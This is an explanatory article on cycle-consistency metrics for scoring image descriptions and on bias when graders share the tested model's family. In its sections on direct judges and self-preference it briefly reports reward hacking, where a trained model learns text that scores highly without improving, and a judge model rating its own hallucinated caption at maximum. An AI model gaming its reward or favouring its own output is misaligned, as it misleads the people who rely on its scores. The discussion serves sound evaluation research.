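# Cycle-consistency scoring of image descriptions and the problem of graders that share the tested model's biases

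## What a cycle-consistency score is and who does the grading

A cycle-consistency score is an automatic measure of how well a model has described an image. One model describes the image in words, and a second model works back from those words toward the image. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the score. Researchers use these scores to rank multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, and as a reward for training them. The method appeals to researchers mainly because nobody has to write a reference description or grade the result by hand.

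*A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle with a photograph of a gray tabby cat with yellow eyes. The cat is standing on a wooden table and touching a black-and-white soccer ball, with an open book and a pair of glasses nearby. One model describes this as "a cat playing with a ball", while another mentions the coat, the eyes, the table, the sort of ball, the book and the glasses. An image generator then receives each description without the photograph. From the short description it might draw a ginger kitten chasing a ball of wool across a carpet, because nothing in the words rules that out. The long description allows much less variation. A final component measures how closely each generated image resembles the photograph, and the long description scores higher. The short description contains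 nothing false, but it scores low because it leaves out most of the scene.

The subject model is the multimodal model under test, which writes the description. The reconstruction model reads the description and tries to recover the original. The comparator is the formula or model that measures how well the recovered item matches. *CycleCap* (2026), which uses the score as a training reward, puts the whole procedure in one line:

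R = Sim(x, G(F(x)))

Here x is the image, F the subject model, G the reconstruction model and Sim the comparator. The score is meant to test only F, but it also depends on G and Sim. A grader is any auxiliary model that helps determine a score, whether it is a reconstruction model, a comparator that is itself a neural network, or a direct judge, which rates the description without a reconstruction step.

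### Three kinds of loop

*A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024) evaluated captioning models without human captions by generating a new picture from a model's caption and comparing it with the original. In one example, the original showed two smiling women holding a big cake, but the caption described a boy waiting for a baseball pitch. The new picture had a cosine similarity of 0.15 to the original. To calculate this, a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The closer the two lists are to pointing in the same direction, the closer the cosine is to 1.

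Comparing the pictures only pixel by pixel would work badly. A faithful description can still produce a drawing with the ball a little further to the left, and Tang and colleagues point out that such a shift creates a large pixel error. The CAMScore metric in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the pictures' meaning and individual objects as well as their pixels.

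A second kind of loop goes from region to text to region. The subject model receives an image with one region marked, say the glasses on the cat's table, and describes that region. The reconstruction model receives the unmarked image and the description, and has to mark the region again. The usual comparator is intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. "An object on the table" could lead the reconstruction model to mark the book or the ball and score zero, whereas "the glasses beside the open book" should score close to one. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) states the premise that a useful region description should be faithful and discriminative enough to recover its source. Because the reconstruction model has the picture, the description only has to single out the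 object, not fully describe its appearance.

The third loop goes from image to text to answers. In *CaptionQA* (2025), a text-only language model answers multiple-choice questions about an image from the description alone. The benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images, about fifty per image. A reader of the long description can easily answer a question about what lies open beside the cat, while a reader of the short one has to guess. *CapProbe* (2026) gives the reader an "uncertain" option so it doesn't have to guess. The comparator in this loop is little more than an answer key, but a person or a model has to write the questions and the key beforehand, so this loop relies more on labels than the other two.

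Designs can also combine these loops. Tang and colleagues redraw the image, then ask a model questions about the original while showing it only the redrawn picture. The description's score therefore depends on two auxiliary models.

### Where the idea came from

The term came to image captioning from work on turning one kind of picture into another. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, the CycleGAN paper, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn horses into zebras without matched pairs of photographs. A network G trained only to produce convincing zebras may produce zebras unrelated to the input horses. They therefore trained a second network F to reverse the change, and penalized the difference between F(G(x)) and x, with the same penalty in the other direction. They compared this to translating a sentence from English into French and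 back, which should give the original sentence. They trace the idea to earlier forward-backward checks in visual tracking and to human translators who check a text by translating it back.

Zhu and colleagues trained the two networks together so that they would fit each other. For scoring, the reconstruction model should not be fitted to the subject model. If it fits one subject model especially well, a good match may be evidence of that fit rather than of a good description.

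Hagiwara, Mukuta and Harada (2019), in *End-to-End Learning Using Cycle Consistency for Image-to-Caption Transformations*, applied the idea to captions, using a dataset of birds and flowers. They counted a caption as faithful if a network could regenerate something close to the input image from it. In an earlier test, a system used the caption to search for the right image. A search can succeed on just the few details that set one image apart from the others, so they preferred regeneration, which needs the other details too.

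By 2024 the loop had moved from training to prompting. *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe an image and DALL·E 3 to redraw it from the description. A separate instance of GPT-4V then compared the two pictures and wrote a hint for the next attempt, over four rounds. On 200 samples from a visual question-answering benchmark, the refined captions supported the right answer 65.2% of the time, a small gain over the 63.2% for captions written in one go. These systems are now outdated, but the setup is still instructive because the same model wrote the descriptions and checked the results.

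### Older ways to score a description

For years the standard method was to compare a caption with reference captions written by people. BLEU counts matching runs of words, CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive runs, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that a parser extracts from each text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) says the main fault of word matching is that it gives low scores to good captions that use new words and high scores to almost any caption that uses familiar ones. References also cost money and omit details. Tang and colleagues note that they work especially badly for long descriptions, because the captions in COCO, a common source of references, tend to be short.

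Hessel and colleagues proposed to drop the references. Their CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, which turns images and texts into vectors in a common space. For a caption vector c and an image vector v the score is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the usual range of values toward the interval from 0 to 1. CLIPScore reached a rank correlation of 51.2 with about 17,000 expert ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. SPICE reached 44.9 and BLEU-4 reached 30.8, although both used references.

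Cui and colleagues argue that a single overall similarity score can confuse the number and positions of objects. They also cite a "modality gap", meaning that models like CLIP represent images and texts differently even in their common space, so comparing the two directly is unreliable. Redrawing the image avoids this gap because the comparator then compares two pictures. The objection has some force but can go too far, since CLIPScore does register at least some errors of detail. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions in which one had a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and it gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

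Direct judges receive the image and the description and return a score. In *Redemption Score*, Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) list bias and heavy computation as weaknesses of these judges. In *Actor as Its Own Critic*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that training with rewards from an outside language model is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce text that scores highly without being better.

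Cycle-consistency scoring is appealing because the overlap between two regions can be measured without anyone's opinion, although one of those regions comes from a model.

### When the grader is a relative of the subject

A cycle-consistency score can do without human labels because an auxiliary model supplies the check, so the score is only as independent as that model. In the formula above, R can rise because F writes better descriptions or because G happens to suit F. Tang and colleagues concede that their own score can mix up the fidelity of the caption with the behavior of the generator and the judge. They have not compared the score with human ratings of captions, and they call that comparison the central validation still required.

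Self-grading, where the subject and grader are the same model, is the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues do this on purpose in their training method, CycleGRPO, where a single model describes an image region and then has to find it from its own description. Same-family grading is a weaker case, where the two models share a developer's line, a backbone (the underlying language model), a vision encoder or a substantial part of their training data. A model's brand name is a poor guide to its family. Molmo-7B-D, for instance, is built on a Qwen language model.

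The main experiment of Tang and colleagues used same-family grading. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the pictures, and models from the Qwen-VL line did the tasks on them. Qwen3-VL 32B had the highest average of the tested models, at 43.74 against 43.49 for InternVL3.5 38B. The shared family raises a suspicion of bias but doesn't prove it. When they replaced Qwen-Image with Stable Diffusion 3.5 in a smaller comparison of five models, Qwen3-VL 32B still came first, and its lead over the smaller InternVL3.5 8B grew slightly, from 0.80 to 0.99 points. The drawing model therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The choice of judge might explain it, since every judge they report on was a Qwen model.

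People worry that self-grading leads to self-preference bias, in which a grader scores its own output higher than its quality warrants. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from direct judging. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph of some wood as showing beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their own averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it the maximum score of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761 for its own captions.

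Family bias is the same tendency toward the output of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured it on text answers. Models from four open model families judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. The Gemma judge gave answers from Gemma models 54.3% of the available support. Judges from the other three families gave the same answers 45.9% on average, so answer quality cannot account for the gap.

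A shared error is a mistake that both the subject model and the grader make, so the grader does not penalize it. Suppose the subject model calls the tabby on the table a lynx. If the reconstruction model also mistakes the cat for a lynx, it will mark exactly the right region, and the wrong word will get a full score without any favoritism. The beehives may be another case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it graded the caption. One example is not enough to tell whether this was a shared error or favoritism.

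Shared errors are common enough to affect grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model judging other models tends to inflate the accuracy of those weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The inflation was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) provides related evidence for vision. Pairs of models from the same family were more alike in which images they failed to use, with an average rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for pairs from different families. On one of the three benchmarks, the difference was only 0.05. The correlation between models from different families is still well above zero, so using a grader from another family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

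Leniency, unlike all of these, is how high a grader scores all subjects on average, whoever wrote the text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) warn in *Play Favorites* that studies comparing a model's scores for its own work with human scores can mistake leniency for self-preference, because a lenient judge also scores its own work highly. When Tang and colleagues swapped the generator, the effect was close to pure leniency. Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised the scores of all five subjects by between 0.7 and 2.7 points without changing their order. Such a shift does not harm a ranking in which every subject has the same grader, but it means that a score of 60 from one grader cannot be compared with a score of 60 from another.

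## Scoring a description by redrawing the image

Scoring by redrawing takes four steps: captioning the image, drawing several new pictures from the caption, comparing each with the original, and averaging the results. Researchers make different choices at each step, and some change the score by more than two good captioning models differ.

### The four steps

The captioning prompt largely decides how much a model writes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Image2Text2Image*, asked for "a short image caption". *CycleCap* uses a much longer prompt, instructing its captioners to write something from which a text-to-image model could recreate the image, including materials, camera angle and any visible text. The longer prompt suits the test better, since a model that follows a request for brevity will lose points. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, gave each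 model the prompt that its developer recommends. This may have been unfair, because BLIP-2 had to continue the words "this is a picture of" while the LLaVA models were asked for a detailed description. They also capped every caption at 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest prompt their image generators supported.

The model that draws the pictures is frozen, meaning it isn't trained further during the evaluation, so the same model grades every subject model. It is usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture that fits the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases*, tried five such generators on satellite images. The average score ran from 71.71 with Text2Earth, which accepts only 77 tokens, to 80.38 with Z-Image, which accepts 512. They chose Z-Image partly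 because it gave the highest score. That is a weak reason on its own, since a generator may raise the scores of good and bad captions alike. An evaluator needs a generator that ranks captions as people would, and comparing average scores cannot identify one. Speed also matters. Text2Earth took 3 seconds per picture, Z-Image 28 and the large FLUX.2 dev model 95.

Most designs compare the two pictures by taking the cosine between their embeddings, but they differ in how the encoder was trained. CLIP's image encoder was trained to match pictures with captions. Huang and colleagues prefer DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without any text, because they think a vision-only encoder is better suited to comparing pictures. LPIPS, an older measure, responds mostly to structure. DreamSim is meant to reproduce people's judgments of how alike two pictures look. Chen, Bahng and their colleagues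 all use it, as does *CycleCap*.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the choice of encoder changes the ranking of captioning models. The scores changed, but four models kept the same order under every encoder. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the comparator, although four models make a small test. Changing the encoder doesn't change the redrawn images, so the result isn't evidence against bias from the generator, although Chen and colleagues present it as such.

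Embedding scores tend to differ little between captioners. When Tang and colleagues used CLIP to compare original images with redrawn ones, six fairly recent captioners all scored between 91.53 and 93.46. Their own method uses questions about the redrawn image and shows more clearly what is lost. The best captioner's redrawn images scored 4.74 points below the originals on general visual questions, 13.30 points below on locating objects, and 19.98 points below on questions that involve reading text in the image. Some of that loss comes from the generator and the judge, and some from the captions.

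The last step deals with chance. A diffusion model draws a different picture for each random seed, the number that fixes its starting noise, so a mediocre caption can get a lucky drawing. Averaging over N drawings reduces the luck:

R = (1/N) · Σ Sim(x, G(y, zₙ))

Here x is the image, y is the caption and zₙ is the noise for drawing n. Chen and colleagues instead use the same noise for every caption, so each caption needs only one drawing. They argue that any difference between two pictures must then come from the words. That is correct, but a harmless change of wording can still shift the whole layout of a picture. The score from a fixed seed is therefore repeatable, but it may not be typical of the scores the caption would get with other seeds.

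### Why a better drawing should mean a better caption

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for redrawing. A good caption should remove as much uncertainty about the image as possible. Information theory expresses this as the mutual information between the image I and the text T:

MI(I; T) = H(I) − H(I|T)

H(I) is the uncertainty about the image before reading the caption, and H(I|T) is what remains afterward. Only the second term depends on the caption. Nobody can compute it directly, but a generator that assigns probabilities p(I|T) to images puts a ceiling on it:

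H(I|T) ≤ E[−log p(I|T)]

If the generator assigns the original image a high probability given the caption, the caption leaves little uncertainty about the image. To turn probabilities into a score, Chen and colleagues assume that image embeddings cluster around a direction on a sphere, so that log-probability falls linearly as cosine distance grows. Their final score is (cosine + 1)/2, so a reported 80 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.60.

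The ceiling is tight only if the generator is perfect, which Chen and colleagues assume at this point in the argument. With a real generator, the score mixes the caption's faults with the generator's.

### CAMScore

Cui and colleagues built the most elaborate comparator of the group. Their CAMScore has FLUX.1 dev draw a picture from the caption and takes five measurements of how it differs from the original.

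The pixel term is the Euclidean distance between the two images, with the original resized to 512 by 512 pixels. The semantic term is the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings.

The object term requires more work. A detector called YOLOv8x finds the objects in each picture, CLIP turns each cropped object into an embedding, and every object in the original gets a cost against every object in the new picture:

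Cost(i, j) = 1 − cos(object i, object j)

The metric then has to decide which object corresponds to which. Taking the cheapest partner for each object in turn could use the same partner twice, so CAMScore applies the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. Suppose the detector finds the cat, the ball and the book in the original photograph but only a cat and a ball in the redrawn one. The costs might be these, with a column of ones standing in for the missing object:

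| Original | New cat | New ball | Missing object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Book | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The assignment with the lowest total pairs cat with cat and ball with ball and leaves the book unmatched, which adds a full point, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3. Cui and colleagues describe this padding only for objects missing from the new picture. An extra object, such as a dog that the captioner invented, may go unpenalized in this term, although it could still lower the semantic one.

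Two spatial terms check whether the matched objects are in the right place. The first compares their bounding boxes:

L = 1 − IoU + d²/c² + αv

IoU is the intersection over union of the boxes, d the distance between their centers, c the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both, and v the difference in their proportions, with α as its weight. The distance term is useful because IoU is zero for any two boxes that do not touch, whether they are close together or at opposite ends of the picture. The second spatial term uses Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates how far away each part of a scene is. With dᵢ as the difference in log depth at pixel i, the error is

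L = (1/n) · Σ dᵢ² − (1/n²) · (Σ dᵢ)²

This is the variance of the differences. If everything in the new picture is twice as far away, each dᵢ has the same value and the error is zero. The term measures only whether things are correctly placed in front of or behind one another.

A small neural network turns the five measurements into one score. Cui and colleagues trained it to predict human ratings of captions, and stopped training when its ranking agreed best with people's. CAMScore needs no reference caption for the image it scores, but it does need human ratings for training. Cui and colleagues do not say which ratings they used, so it is hard to judge how different their test data were from the training data.

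### Agreement with people

The usual test is Flickr8k-Expert, a set of expert ratings that Hessel and colleagues used to test CLIPScore. Kendall's tau-c measures agreement between the metric and the experts by comparing the number of caption pairs they rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders.

| Metric | Redraws the image | Fitted to human ratings | Tau-c × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
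| CLIPScore | No | No | 51.2 |
| Image2Text2Image | Yes | No | 53.5 |
| PAC-S | No | No | 54.3 |
| CAMScore | Yes | Yes | 55.6 |

PAC-S is a version of CLIPScore that uses a further-trained CLIP. It beats the plain redraw score without drawing anything, so these figures give only modest support to the claim that the gain comes from redrawing. CAMScore leads PAC-S by 1.3 points, and the lead disappears if Cui and colleagues remove any one of the five measurements. Without the semantic term the correlation falls to 43.5, which suggests that CLIP accounts for most of CAMScore's performance too. The captions are also easy by current standards. A retrieval system picked them from existing captions, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a short sentence matches the picture, and a metric could do well on it and still miss a wrong detail in a long description.

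Cui and colleagues report a case in which CAMScore ranked two descriptions of a drawing of sweets in the wrong order. People rated "a doodle of various sweets" at 0.89 and "a photo of various sweets" at 0.42, while CAMScore gave them 0.52 and 0.58. The object detector works poorly on images that are not photographs.

Image2Text2Image is much simpler than CAMScore, which came out two months later. Its predecessor, *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation*, used GPT-4 to make the pictures. Image2Text2Image uses Stable Diffusion 3 to draw a picture from the description, embeds both images with DINOv2, and takes the cosine similarity of the embeddings as the score. Huang and colleagues trained nothing on human ratings.

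For their human check, they took images with five human-written captions each and redrew the images from those captions. The average cosine was about 0.67 with the right captions and about 0.47 with captions that did not match the image. The gap of 0.2 shows that the score can separate true captions from wrong ones, but people only wrote captions for this check, and nobody rated the quality of machine-written ones. Such scores are best read against 0.47 rather than 0, because even wrong captions average that much.

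A harder test used M-HalDetect, a collection of detailed machine descriptions in which people had marked the false parts. The metric had to score a true caption above a hallucinated sentence. Image2Text2Image did this 57.3% of the time and CLIPScore 35.2%, while chance would give 50%. A baseline based only on length got 15.3%, so the hallucinated sentences were probably longer in most pairs, and CLIPScore may have scored them higher for their extra detail. In one of the pairs that Image2Text2Image got wrong, it gave 0.86 to a hallucinated caption that described a lunch box as a black suitcase on a wooden table.

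Chen and colleagues report more encouraging results on errors of detail. They used a language model to paraphrase human captions faithfully and to make near-copies that each contained one mistake, such as a wrong object. Their redraw score averaged 80.21 for the paraphrases and 77.48 for the flawed copies, while CLIPScore was slightly higher for the flawed copies. On satellite captions ranked by experts, many of them long, the redraw score reached a tau-c of 35.19, compared with 31.48 for CLIPScore. Both figures are low, and the advantage is again a few points.

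### From raw scores to a trained reward model

Every redraw score requires at least one run of an image generator. Bahng and colleagues run the generator only to label a large set of captions with this score. They then train a second model, CycleReward, on those labels to predict which of two captions is better without drawing anything.

Bahng and colleagues started with 7,600 images and 11 captioning models of between 0.5 and 40 billion parameters, including some older ones that they expected to write short or hallucinated captions. Stable Diffusion 3 redrew the image from each caption, and DreamSim measured its similarity to the original. Each image's 11 captions formed 55 pairs, and the caption with the higher score in each pair counted as the better one. The researchers removed duplicates, pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.005 and pairs in which the better caption scored below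 0.7. This left 398,000 pairs. Another 468,000 came from the reverse loop, bringing the total to 866,000.

The reward model r has 477 million parameters and builds on BLIP, an older vision-language model. For an image x with a winning caption y₁ and a losing caption y₂, training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the winner gets a much higher reward than the loser. Only the order of the two captions enters, not the size of the gap between their redraw scores. That turned out to matter a great deal. When Bahng and colleagues trained the model to predict the scores themselves, its accuracy on a benchmark of detailed captions fell from 58.02% to 41.87%. The raw numbers seem to contain much that has little to do with the caption.

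On the same benchmark, DetailCaps-4870, the raw redraw score picked the better caption 56.46% of the time, and CLIPScore did so 51.66% of the time. CycleReward reached 58.02% when trained on caption pairs alone and 60.50% with both training sets. The benchmark's correct answers come from GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these figures measure agreement with three direct judges. Bahng and colleagues also compared the scores with human preferences on two sets of 1,000 caption pairs. The raw score agreed with people on 58.6% and 61.2% of pairs, and CycleReward with both training sets agreed on 66.5% and 63.8%.

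They then changed the parts one at a time, retrained the caption-only reward model and tested it on DetailCaps-4870:

| Part | Choice | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 3 | 58.02 |
| Generator | FLUX schnell | 56.54 |
| Generator | SDXL-Turbo | 56.42 |
| Comparator | DreamSim | 58.02 |
| Comparator | CLIP | 57.90 |
| Comparator | LPIPS | 53.16 |

The generators differ by less than two points. DreamSim and CLIP perform almost equally, so these results give little reason to prefer DreamSim over CLIP, but LPIPS is clearly worse. A measure that responds mostly to structure will give a faithful caption a lower score whenever the generator arranges the scene differently.

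Bahng and colleagues also tested whether averaging the raw score over more seeds could make it as good as the trained reward model. The score improved at first, but the gain tapered off at around five seeds, and no number they tried brought it close. The gain tapers off because averaging N drawings divides the variance due to the seed by N, so five drawings remove 80% of it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the drawings share. They give an example with a text about a bird and two photographs, one of a red bird and one of a blue bird. The text fits the red bird, and the generator follows the text faithfully. But it draws a typical bird in the center of the frame, and the photograph of the blue bird happens to have that composition, so it scores higher. A new seed would probably produce another typical bird in the center.

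CycleReward can beat the signal it learned from, probably because errors of this kind differ in direction from image to image, so many of them cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. It also starts with what BLIP already learned about images and text. However, this means that as a grader it may share the BLIP family's biases, and BLIP-2 was also one of the captioners in its training set.

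### The loop in reverse

The same idea works from text to image to text. A generator draws a picture from a prompt, a multimodal model describes the picture, and a text comparator measures how close the description is to the prompt. This loop tests the generator and uses the multimodal model as the grader. *Text-to-Image-to-Text Translation using Cycle Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2018) used it to train an image generator, penalizing the generator whenever a captioning network failed to recover the words of the original caption.

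For their 468,000 reverse pairs, Bahng and colleagues used four image generators, each with three seeds, to draw each prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B described the twelve pictures, and SBERT, a model that turns sentences into embeddings, was used to compare the descriptions with the prompt. Results were weaker in this direction. On GenAI-Bench, where people rated how well pictures fit their prompts, the raw score reached 52.52% and the reward model trained on these pairs reached 55.20%, while VQAScore, a direct measure based on a model's answer to whether the picture shows the text, reached 64.13%. On detailed captions, VQAScore reached only 50.24%, so cycle scores seem to have an advantage mainly on long descriptions.

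Bahng and colleagues also define the reverse score for any existing pair of image and caption. For such a pair, the score is the similarity between the caption and what the grader would have written about the same image. This makes it a poor choice for testing captioners, because a subject model that writes like LLaVA would score higher for its phrasing alone. Bahng and colleagues note that SBERT is sensitive to style.

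They also work out what the two directions measure together. If each score behaves like a log-probability, the sum is

log p(x|y) + log p(y|x) = log p(x, y) + log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The last term is the pointwise mutual information, which is high when the image and the text each make the other much more likely. The term before it is high when the pair is common, so the score favors ordinary scenes with ordinary captions. The derivation also assumes that the captioner and the generator have learned the same distribution, which Bahng and colleagues think may hold if both trained on the same data. That assumption is harder to meet in an independent evaluation, which needs the two models to be different.

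### CycleCap: training a captioner on the score

If a score contains little besides noise and the grader's quirks, a model trained on it should improve only on that score. *CycleCap*, from March 2026, comes close to testing this. It uses four captioners with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one from InternVL and three from Qwen-VL. A frozen Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 dev redraws the images, and DreamSim compares them with the originals.

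The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. The captioner writes eight captions for an image, and each receives its redraw score Rᵢ as a reward. The method then compares each caption with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes captions with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, a generator that raises the scores of all eight captions by the same amount doesn't change Aᵢ. All drawings for one image use the same seed. One pass over the 83,000 training images takes about 660,000 drawings, and a full run took between 270 and 430 GPU-hours.

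The results for the largest captioner, Qwen2-VL-7B, follow. The first three benchmarks test how complete and correct a caption is, and MMHal scores hallucination from 0 to 6, where higher is better.

| Training | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.73 | 70.47 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| Caption pairs of Bahng and colleagues | 62.03 | 70.59 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| RICO-Flash | 62.93 | 68.83 | 75.30 | 3.92 |
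| CycleCap, Stable Diffusion 3 | 63.06 | 72.95 | 76.38 | 4.02 |
| CycleCap, FLUX.1 dev | 63.64 | 73.73 | 77.25 | 4.02 |

RICO-Flash is the same captioner after training on captions that GPT-4o had corrected by comparing the original images with redrawn ones. The three smaller captioners also improved on all four benchmarks. None of these benchmarks involves redrawing, so the improvements are the best evidence so far that the redraw score contains information about captions. The gains are small, mostly one to four points on the 100-point scales.

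Some of CycleCap's lead over the earlier methods comes from its larger set of images. When CycleCap and training on preference pairs used the same set of roughly 7,000 images, CycleCap scored 62.33 against 61.78 on CompreCap and 74.47 against 74.41 on CapsBench. Longer captions generally don't explain the gains. Qwen2-VL-7B's captions were about 385 tokens long both before and after training, and Qwen2-VL-2B improved while its captions became slightly shorter. The case of Qwen2.5-VL-3B is less clear, because its captions grew by 13% and it had some of the largest gains.

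The comparator mattered more here than in the experiments of Bahng and colleagues. The 2-billion-parameter captioner's CapsBench score rose from 69.70 to 72.11 with DreamSim as the reward and to 71.16 with CLIP, but fell to 64.05 with LPIPS. CLIP did better than DreamSim on the hallucination benchmark MMHal, scoring 3.94 against 3.71. Replacing Stable Diffusion 3 with FLUX schnell changed very little. A poor comparator does more damage in training than in a ranking because the captioner learns to write descriptions that the comparator scores highly.

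### One caption over five seeds

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of averaging. Suppose an evaluator redraws the long description of the tabby cat from five seeds and gets similarities of 0.74, 0.69, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.74. The mean is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.031. The standard error of the mean, which indicates how much the mean might change with five other seeds, is 0.031/√5, or about 0.014.

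Another model's caption for the same photograph averages 0.72, with the same spread. The difference of 0.01 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.02, so five drawings per caption are too few to show which caption is better. With one seed each, the captions could have scored 0.77 and 0.68 by chance, and one would have looked clearly better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many drawings, or 20 per caption. If the generator always draws the ball too large, and this lowers each score by 0.05, the average over 20 drawings will still be 0.05 too low.

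Comparing two models over many images is easier because the random variation between seeds also averages out across images. With 500 images and one drawing for each, the seed adds an error of only 0.031/√500, or about 0.0014, to a model's average score. An evaluator who wants to rank models with a limited number of drawings should therefore add more images before adding more seeds. Several seeds per image are worthwhile when choosing between captions of one picture.

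## Scoring a description by finding the region again or answering questions

An image generator has to fill in whatever a caption leaves out, which adds noise to every score based on redrawing the image. The region loop and the question loop avoid this noise because the grader only has to find an object or answer questions.

### Finding the region again

A mask is the set of pixels that make up a region. If M is the original mask and M̂ the one that the reconstruction model produces from the description, the score is their intersection over union (IoU):

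IoU(M, M̂) = |M ∩ M̂| / |M ∪ M̂|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels.

Suppose the glasses on the cat's table cover 12,000 pixels. The reconstruction model marks 11,000 pixels, and 9,000 of them belong to the glasses. Together the two masks cover 12,000 + 11,000 − 9,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 9,000/14,000, or 0.64. If the reconstruction model instead marks the glasses and the open book as one region of 60,000 pixels, its mask includes all of the glasses, but the IoU is only 12,000/60,000, or 0.20.

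The size of the object also affects the score. A square box 200 pixels wide that is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low still has an IoU of 0.96. The same error with a box 20 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.68, although the description may be just as good. An evaluator should therefore compare subject models only on the same regions.

A single attempt at finding the region can give a misleading score, because the reconstruction model chooses its output partly at random. Suppose the region contains a pair of glasses, and the model makes six attempts from the description "an object on the table". In this invented example, it marks the book three times, the ball twice and the glasses once. The IoU is 0.90 for the glasses and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.15. Given "the glasses beside the open book", the model might mark the glasses all six times and average 0.90. With one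 attempt each, the vague description would have a one in six chance of scoring as well as the precise one. Averaging over K attempts therefore measures how reliably the model can find the region from its description.

### CycleGRPO, where one model does both jobs

CycleGRPO, the self-grading method that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses this average as a training reward. They started with SAMTok, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that can read and write masks as special tokens, and trained it on about 20,000 images with object masks but no captions.

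Each training step has two stages, or rollouts. In the captioning rollout, the model writes six descriptions of the marked region. In the localization rollout, it tries to find the region six times from each description, which makes 36 attempts per image. With sᵢₖ as the score of attempt k for description i, the two rewards are

caption reward Cᵢ = (1/6) · Σ sᵢₖ

localization reward Lᵢₖ = Cᵢ · sᵢₖ

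The caption reward is the average from the example above. The localization reward multiplies each attempt's score by that average, which is meant to keep the model from learning much from a lucky hit. If one attempt from the precise description scores 0.94, its reward is 0.90 · 0.94, or about 0.85. The one successful attempt from the vague description gets only 0.15 · 0.90, or about 0.14. Training then compares the rewards within a group, as in CycleCap.

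CycleCap keeps its image generator frozen, whereas CycleGRPO trains the grader along with the subject. A rising reward during CycleGRPO training could therefore mean that the descriptions are better, that the model has become better at finding things, or that the two roles have adapted to each other. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a grader from outside the training loop.

Zhang and colleagues explain both rewards in terms of IoU, but their mask-based training didn't compute it. Turning 36 sets of tokens into masks for every image would have been slow, so they compared the tokens directly. An exact match with the original tokens earned 1.0. An attempt earned 0.8 if it got the first mask token right, which identifies the rough spatial cluster, and 0.4 if it got little more than the markers around the mask tokens right. Six attempts graded 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4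 would give a caption reward of 0.80. This coarse scale may do little harm to the descriptions, since a good description has to identify the object, not trace its outline. But two masks that overlap almost completely may still have different tokens, so the reward tracked overlap less closely than the IoU formula suggests.

More descriptions and more attempts per description raised the model's average on DLC-Bench, a test of region descriptions, but the gains levelled off. The average rose from 61.9 to 63.9 with two descriptions and two attempts at each, to 67.7 with six of each, and to 67.9 with ten of each, which takes 100 attempts per image. Zhang and colleagues always changed both numbers together, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from steadier grading and how much from having more descriptions to choose between.

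### How the trained model did with outside graders

*Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced DLC-Bench, which is itself a question loop, with 892 questions about 100 marked regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted lists of properties for about a third of the regions, and people then corrected the lists and turned them into questions. The grader, Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 8B, reads the description and picks the statement that fits it.

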